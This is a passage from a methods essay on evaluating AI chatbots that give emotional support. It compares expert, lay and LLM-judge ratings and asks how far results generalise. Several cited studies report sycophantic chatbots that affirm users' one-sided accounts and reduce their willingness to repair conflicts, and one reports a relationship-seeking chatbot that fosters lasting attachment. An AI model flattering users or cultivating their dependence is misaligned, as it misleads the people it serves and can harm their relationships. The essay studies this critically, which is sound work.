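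The study closest to emotional support compared LLM judges with experts but not with lay participants. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) used 18 Japanese counselling sessions in which language models played both counsellor and client. Fifteen counselling experts rated the sessions from 1 to 5 on five qualities, with eight to ten experts per session. Four LLM judges scored each session three times.

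All four judges gave higher scores than the expert panel on overall quality, by 1.2 to 1.9 points, and on how well the counsellor handled clients' arguments against change, by 0.9 to 1.5 points. The second result is weak evidence because the simulated clients hardly resisted and the experts barely agreed on that quality (a single-rater ICC of 0.03). Some judges were close to the panel on other qualities. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 was within 0.1 points on partnership and on drawing out the client's own reasons for change.

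If the judges were merely generous, researchers could subtract the difference. But three of them also reversed the experts' ranking of two versions of the same AI counsellor. One version had minimal instructions, and the other had to follow a structured sequence and reflect back what the client had said before asking each question. These are the average scores for overall quality:

| Rater | Minimal instructions | Structured instructions |
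|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | 2.39 | 3.22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.61 | 4.14 |
| Fable 5 | 4.44 | 3.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.03 | 3.97 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.72 | 4.92 |

A developer who relied on GPT-5.5 or Fable 5 would have kept the version that experts liked less. Claude Opus 4.8 also scored that version higher, but by only 0.06 points. Each version had only six sessions, so the reversals might not recur with new sessions, but the test for an interaction between rater and version was highly significant. The experts complained of premature advice and shallow responses to emotion, while the model judges often gave higher scores for a respectful tone, clear structure and quick planning. Some judges' scores were very consistent from one run to the next, but that didn't guarantee they were close to the experts' scores.

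### Why one group's agreement doesn't carry over

A judge that agrees with experts can still be a poor guide to lay people's views, even if experts and lay people partly agree, because the judge's agreement with experts may come from standards that lay people don't hold. If a judge's scores correlate at 0.7 with experts' scores, and experts' scores correlate at 0.4 with lay people's, the correlation between the judge's scores and lay people's could be anywhere from −0.37 to 0.93.

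*What Users Cannot See* has a milder example. On endorsement, its two LLM judges agreed less with the lay average (kappas of 0.40 and 0.34) than with the experts' average (0.63 and 0.65). The judges' scores are therefore weak evidence of what lay raters notice, and they don't show whether anyone felt understood.

Researchers can formally test whether an LLM judge can replace a group of human raters. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compares the model with each rater in turn, making some allowance for its lower cost, and accepts it if it beats at least half of them. *AltRA-Test* (2026) checks whether agreement within the panel falls by more than a tolerable amount when the model replaces some raters. This second test works even when different people have rated different replies, and about 100 replies are often enough.

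Both tests compare a model with the people on the panel. If those people barely agree with each other, a model can pass without its scores meaning much, so *AltRA-Test* recommends reporting the human agreement alongside the result. Neither test can detect a mistake that the model shares with the panel. For example, a model that overlooks endorsement as often as lay people do could pass with a lay panel. Researchers who want to use one model as the judge for both groups should test it separately against each.

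### What to report when the groups disagree

Before collecting any ratings, researchers should write down which group's verdict will decide each claim. Otherwise they can choose the more flattering group afterwards and dismiss the other as untrained or out of touch. If the groups then disagree, the main result should give both verdicts, with the size of the interaction and its confidence interval. For two chatbots, it might read:

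> The 300 lay raters scored chatbot A 0.4 points higher than B (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 0.6). The 12 family therapists scored B 0.5 points higher than A (0.1 to 0.9), and nine of them preferred B. The gap between A and B differed by 0.9 points between the two groups (0.5 to 1.3).

The count of nine out of 12 matters because an expert average can hide different ideas of quality. Among the three psychiatrists studied by Jafari and colleagues, one's scores for empathy and boundaries in the replies were strongly correlated (0.90), while another's were nearly uncorrelated (0.05). Publishing each expert's ratings lets readers see whether the profession as a whole or only a few of its members disagree with the public.

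If a journal or a company insists on a single overall score, the researchers should say how much weight each group has and whether a different weighting would change which chatbot ranks first. If they corrected the lay figures, they should also report the raw ones, the sensitivity and specificity for each chatbot, and the number of cases they are based on.

The researchers should then publish some of the replies on which the groups differed most, with the raters' reasons. If therapists marked down the memorial reply because it assumes the sister didn't care, and lay raters praised it for taking the woman's side, both groups noticed the same sentence but judged it differently. If the lay raters never mentioned that sentence, the researchers could point it out to a new lay group and see whether the scores change.

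## How far the results carry

Any evaluation uses particular raters, replies and models, but its readers usually want to know about other people, replies and models. A study in which 300 Americans read 50 replies from one chatbot can soon be cited as evidence of how well AI comforts bereaved people. Before generalizing that far, researchers should ask whether the result would hold for people who needed help, over weeks of use, in other countries, with everyday messages and with the next model.

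### From onlookers to people seeking help

Most lay raters judge replies to somebody else's problem. They may imagine being that person, but they aren't upset themselves. Unlike someone using a chatbot, they also often don't know that an AI wrote the reply.

In a 2024 experiment, Yin, Jia and Wakslak asked people to describe a difficult situation of their own, then sent each of them a reply from either a person or Bing Chat. The chatbot's replies generally made people feel more heard, but the advantage disappeared when they believed that an AI had written the reply. Ovsyannikova and colleagues' account of the experiment adds that human and chatbot replies did equally well when labeled accurately. In their own experiment, onlookers still chose the AI's reply 62% of the time under accurate labels. The two experiments used different replies, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it fits the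 idea that onlookers overestimate how much recipients will like an AI's reply.

Labelling a reply as written by a human or an AI seems to matter most when the reply expresses warmth. According to Harvard's summary of experiments by Rubin and colleagues (2025), AI replies that focused on understanding the person scored almost the same whether participants thought a human or an AI had written them. Replies that expressed care or shared feeling scored higher when participants thought a human had written them.

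Festor and colleagues found a weaker label effect among onlookers reading break-up advice. In their first experiment the label made no significant difference, although they excluded the 31% of participants who couldn't recall their instructions. In the second they repeated the label on every page. Advice labelled as AI-written then scored lower than advice labelled as human-written, both for overall quality (3.60 against 3.91) and for sharing the friend's feelings (3.08 against 3.41). Raters still scored the AI's advice higher than the human advice for overall quality under either label. Festor and colleagues note that they didn't measure whether their raters needed empathy, and that people who do need it might react differently.

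High ratings don't mean that people would choose AI support. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants chose whether each reply would come from a human or an AI, and the labels were truthful. Across four studies, they chose a human 57% to 62% of the time, according to *The AI Empathy Paradox* on Michael Inzlicht's website, but rated the AI's replies higher when they chose the AI. Selection may explain some of the higher ratings, since people rated AI replies only when they had chosen to receive them. Three of the studies used imagined situations, and the fourth used participants' own.

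Papers don't always use the word "recipient" for someone who received a reply. *Empathy on Demand* (2026), for example, reports recipients' perceptions of support after verbal harassment, but the 431 people in that part of the paper rated replies that the researchers had collected in an earlier study.

To check whether onlookers' judgments carry over to people who have a current problem, researchers can recruit some of these people, have the same systems reply to their messages, and ask them the question that the onlookers answered. Researchers should tell both groups who wrote the replies and ask whether they believed it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), only 64% of participants who were truthfully told that they were chatting with another person believed it. If onlookers prefer chatbot A to chatbot B by 0.5 points and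 the people with problems prefer it by 0.1, the onlookers' result carries over at only a fifth of its original size.

### From one reply to weeks of use

Ratings can substitute for outcome measures only if the systems that score higher also help people more. Four recent experiments measured both ratings and outcomes.

Maier and colleagues entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. The trial compared a *sycophantic* chatbot, which affirmed whatever users thought, with a neutral one, a challenging one and no chatbot. Participants with a chatbot discussed personal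 dilemmas with it up to 12 times.

The other two studies were narrower. In *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) gave 13 people three versions of an exercise coach over six weeks. The versions differed only in how much empathy they expressed. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) tested one session with a chatbot that helps people rethink their beliefs about a break-up against a survey-only session.

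| Study | What users rated higher | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Maier and colleagues | The AI adviser, by about 0.9 standard deviations on trust and quality of advice | Average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 after none, with no significant differences |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | The sycophantic chatbot over the neutral one, for helpfulness and feeling understood | Its users were slightly less satisfied with their real social contacts (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7) |
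| Li, Liang and colleagues | Often the version without empathy, for being engaging and useful | Step counts rose more with the more empathetic versions |
| *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* | The chatbot, at 7.92 against 5.80 out of 10 for whether they would recommend it | The chatbot's users had a lasting fall in distress |

Ratings and outcomes agreed only in the last study, where the alternative was no conversation. The other three are weaker evidence against ratings than the table suggests. In the donation experiment, a larger donation wasn't necessarily better for the donor, and the AI and human advisers who named a figure suggested nearly the same amount, about £37 and £36. The experiment could also have missed a real difference, since its results are consistent with people giving anywhere from £8 less to £3 more after AI advice than after human advice. The drop in social satisfaction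 was small, and Ibrahim and colleagues had registered that measure as exploratory. The exercise study had thirteen participants, too few to settle anything. Still, none of the three gives a reason to use high ratings to predict benefit.

There is less evidence on whether expert ratings do better. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) came closest to testing this, in a trial with 2,302 people in Britain. Most spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, while a control group discussed hobbies. Licensed professionals had graded sample advice for harm, and the researchers trained a language model on those grades to screen every message. The model flagged only 0.09% of the messages as potentially harmful, and the system replaced them before anyone saw them.

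Two to three weeks later, about 76% of the people who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice. Their wellbeing was no better or worse than that of the people who had talked about hobbies. Nearly all of the advice met the professionals' standard, but meeting it didn't mean that the advice helped. The trial blocked the few messages that failed, so it can't show whether they would have done harm.

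Participants' own ratings only partly predicted whether they followed the advice. They were more likely to follow it if they had intended to or had found it surprising. Once the researchers had accounted for those two ratings, the ratings of how valuable, concrete or safe the advice was did not improve the prediction.

The trial also shows how a correlation with better outcomes can mislead. People who followed GPT-4o's advice improved more than people who didn't, but people in the control group who followed tips about their hobbies improved at least as much. The difference probably comes more from the kind of person who follows advice than from what GPT-4o told them. In the same way, even if users who felt understood did better, a chatbot that made everyone feel more understood might not improve their outcomes.

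The most important outcome for the memorial reply is whether endorsement keeps the sisters apart. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that sycophantic replies reduced people's willingness to repair a conflict by 28% in a hypothetical chat and 10% in a live one. A study that only had people read replies might therefore exaggerate the harm. In a further experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that people blamed the other person no more after one sycophantic conversation than after a neutral one.

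These results can both be right, because blaming someone is different from being unwilling to make up with them. The comparison chatbots may also have differed. In the study that found an effect, the non-sycophantic chatbot mentioned the other person and their point of view more often. Some of the gap may have come from that chatbot encouraging people to think about the other person, rather than from harm done by agreement.

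Repeated use has effects that a single session can't reveal. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports that a chatbot designed to seek a relationship improved people's mood at first, but the improvement shrank with repeated use and brought no lasting gain in wellbeing, while attachment to the chatbot persisted. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), however, people who used a purpose-built wellbeing app for six weeks reported 0.33 standard deviations more positive emotion than a control group, though no less negative emotion.

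Some effects of using AI have little to do with what any reply says, so a panel that judges only the replies can miss them. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, asked 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Those who stopped for two weeks became slightly less lonely (by 0.10 standard deviations) and saw more people in person. Most had used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and some said they had started asking friends and colleagues instead.

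In a trial to test whether ratings predict outcomes, researchers should collect users' ratings on the day of the conversation and have experts rate the transcripts before anyone knows the outcomes. Some weeks later, they should measure users' wellbeing, contact with the other people involved, and dependence on the chatbot. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) measures emotional dependence by how distressed people feel when separated from the chatbot and how much they think they need it. The trial also needs several versions of the chatbot, because two versions provide only one comparison between a difference in ratings and a difference in outcomes.

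### From one country to another

Ibrahim and colleagues studied Americans, and Luettgau and colleagues studied people in Britain. Most lay raters in this field come from the same two countries. A reply that treats a missed memorial as proof of indifference may sound presumptuous in one place but like an ordinary inference in another where attending is a strict duty.

In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2026) tried to build an evaluation of health chatbots from local knowledge in India. They interviewed five civil-society organisations that work on health and used the interviews to choose topics and rating criteria. Fifteen people then wrote 810 questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, and 23 native speakers rated answers from three language models.

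Many of the questions were as much about family as about medicine. In one example the researchers gave the writers, a woman whose gynaecologist tells her mother everything wants to change doctors without making it awkward. A rater elsewhere might look only for advice on medical confidentiality, but the organisations wanted answers that took the user's family and social situation into account.

The raters felt able to judge whether an answer was clear and relevant, but found accuracy hard to judge even when asked only for a general impression. Hamna and colleagues concluded that experts need a separate rubric for accuracy and safety. The organisations also said that community health workers tended to prefer short answers, while patients and carers liked longer, more reassuring ones. This resembles the differences between professionals and the public elsewhere. However, it is the organisations'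 impression, and nobody compared the two groups' ratings.

LLM judges were a poor substitute for the local raters. The two judges' ratings correlated with each other at about 0.40, but with people's ratings at only about 0.13. People preferred Qwen3's answers overall, while GPT-4o preferred those of Sarvam-M, an Indian model. Noise in the human ratings may explain part of the low correlation. If those ratings had a reliability of 0.2, even a judge that scored every answer exactly at its true quality would correlate with them at only √0.2, or about 0.45.

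Local raters don't necessarily represent the local population. The 15 question writers, 12 of whom also rated answers, were aged 19 to 36. All of them used chatbots regularly, and 14 had studied beyond school. They may have little in common with a rural patient who has never used a chatbot. But local raters do have an advantage over outsiders. Hamna and colleagues cite research in which raters living outside a region were more likely than residents to accept stereotyped depictions of it as representative.

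It is hard to find studies in which lay people and experts in several countries rate the same replies. Swedish clinicians and Japanese counselling experts have rated AI support, but they answered different questions about different texts, so comparing their scores reveals little about culture. A proper check would use both groups in both countries. If lay people scored a set of replies 0.8 points higher than therapists did in Britain, but only 0.1 points higher in India, the gap would depend on the country, and a British study of it shouldn't guide an Indian one. Before paying for such a study, researchers could ask a few therapists and bereaved people in the new country to explain their ratings of translated replies. Their explanations may show that a question means something different there.

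### From chosen messages to everyday ones

Researchers often take messages from advice forums or invent them, and neither method gives a random sample of what people tell chatbots. Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages. Even when people asked Claude for personal guidance, only 12% of the conversations were about relationships, compared with 27% about health and 26% about careers, according to the University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice*.

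The mix of topics can change a headline figure. Suppose a chatbot endorses one-sided accounts in 40% of its replies about relationships and 10% of its other personal guidance. A study that used only family quarrels would report 40%. Across all personal guidance, the rate would be:

0.12 × 40% + 0.88 × 10% = 13.6%

Like weighting a sample of raters, this adjustment corrects the proportion of quarrels, but it can't make quarrels posted on a forum resemble those people mention in private.

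Forum users are also an unusual group to compare chatbots with. Maier and colleagues point out that people on Reddit tend to argue, so a chatbot may look sycophantic beside them simply because it is polite. Their own experiment used ordinary participants as the human advisers. The AI affirmed the advisee's plans in 87% of conversations, and the humans did so in 47%. Chatbots therefore still agreed more than people did in a fairer comparison, at least for decisions about a donation.

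Some researchers choose unusual items on purpose. Festor and colleagues used the 50 pieces of human advice and the 50 pieces of AI advice that earlier readers had found most human, which left out typical AI writing. Ibrahim and colleagues asked about actions that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship, because blind agreement could do harm there. Such items help researchers detect an effect, but not estimate how often it occurs in ordinary use.

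Writing new messages introduces its own distortions. In the Indian project, an example question about snakebite led people to write several about rat bites, and the questions they made up were less urgent than those patients face. Real chatbot logs, however, are full of fragments such as "Tell me about implants", which make sense only after the messages before them. Hamna and colleagues left the questions they had adapted from logs out of the final ratings.

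A model's reply to a single message is also a poor guide to how it behaves in a conversation. When Maier and colleagues asked the model directly how to split the £97, it gave everything to charity all 20 times. In live chats, the donations it suggested averaged about £37. The woman whose sister missed the memorial might mention in her fourth message that she had never told her sister the date, and a reply to her first message can't take that into account.

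No source is good enough alone, so researchers should combine two or three, such as forum posts, logs from users who have agreed to share them, and problems that participants bring. They should report the results for each source separately. If chatbot A does better than chatbot B on forum posts but worse on participants' own problems, averaging the two results would hide that difference, which is the most useful finding.

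### From one model to the next

A study may have tested a much older AI model than its publication date suggests. Festor and colleagues used a January 2024 version of GPT-4 in their 2026 paper, and Ibrahim and colleagues ran their experiments in early 2026 with a November 2024 version of GPT-4o.

A newer model may not score better. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), experts ranked AI advice above the most popular advice on Reddit, but they ranked GPT-4o above the newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy.

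Even the exact version of a model may not be enough to identify the system a study tested. Ibrahim and colleagues made their sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots from the same model by changing its instructions. For the neutral chatbot, they also added a second step that removed validating language. A study should therefore report the instructions and settings as well as the version and the dates when it collected the replies.

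The findings that experts prefer human work and that lay people notice no difference are both about particular texts. Trained readers who had preferred human fiction changed their minds once researchers fine-tuned the existing model. A finding of no difference can become outdated just as easily, because the next version may endorse users' accounts so bluntly that anyone would notice, or may hardly endorse them at all.

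Some parts of a study should outlast the model:

| Part of the study | How long it is likely to hold |
|---|---|
| The design, the questions and the definition of endorsement | For years, unless people start using chatbots very differently |
| The kind of mistake that raters make, such as missing endorsement | Probably across several models, though it needs retesting |
| The size of that mistake, such as catching 60% of cases | Only for replies in which endorsement is about as easy to spot |
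| The ranking of models, or the share of replies that endorse | Until the model or its instructions change |

This kind of mistake seems likely to persist because it probably depends on the reader's position. A lay rater has heard only one side of the quarrel and can easily mistake agreement with that side for sympathy, whichever model wrote the response. But raters also change. Festor and colleagues suggest that people may have become used to AI-written support, which would weaken the effect of an AI label over time.

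Researchers can separate changes in raters from changes in models by including some old replies, unmarked, in each new study. Suppose that a chatbot's replies averaged 3.9 two years ago, and that today's raters give those old replies an average of 3.6 and the new version's replies 3.8. The raters have become 0.3 points stricter, and the chatbot has improved by 0.2. Without the old replies, researchers would see only a drop from 3.9 to 3.8 and might conclude that the chatbot had got slightly worse.

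### Rewriting an overstated conclusion

Suppose a study of the memorial reply ends with the sentence "The chatbot understood the grieving woman and gave her good support." It doesn't mention who judged the reply or what they judged, and no lay sample or expert panel could establish either half of it. A lay sample could support a conclusion like this one:

In October 2026, 300 adults from a US online panel read one invented message about a sister who missed a memorial, and the reply from chatbot A (version 2.1, default instructions). They knew an AI had written the reply. They rated how understood they would have felt if they had sent the message, and the average was 4.3 out of 5 (95% confidence interval 4.2 to 4.4).

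An expert panel could support a different one:

> In October 2026, 12 family therapists read the same message and the reply from chatbot A (version 2.1, default instructions). The therapists were drawn at random from a US state's licensing register and trained in a written definition. Eleven of the 12 (92%, 95% confidence interval 62% to nearly 100%) said yes when asked whether the reply states as fact what the sister feels or why she stayed away.

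We can't conclude that the lay participants found the reply fair to the sister, because nobody asked them. The therapists judged the reply's wording and not what happened to the woman afterwards, so their judgments don't show that it harmed her.

Both conclusions are about a single reply. To make a claim about how chatbot A answers bereaved people, the researchers would need many messages from a source they can describe, and they would have to name that source in the claim. For instance, they might begin it with "In replies to 200 messages that bereaved users of chatbot A agreed to share".
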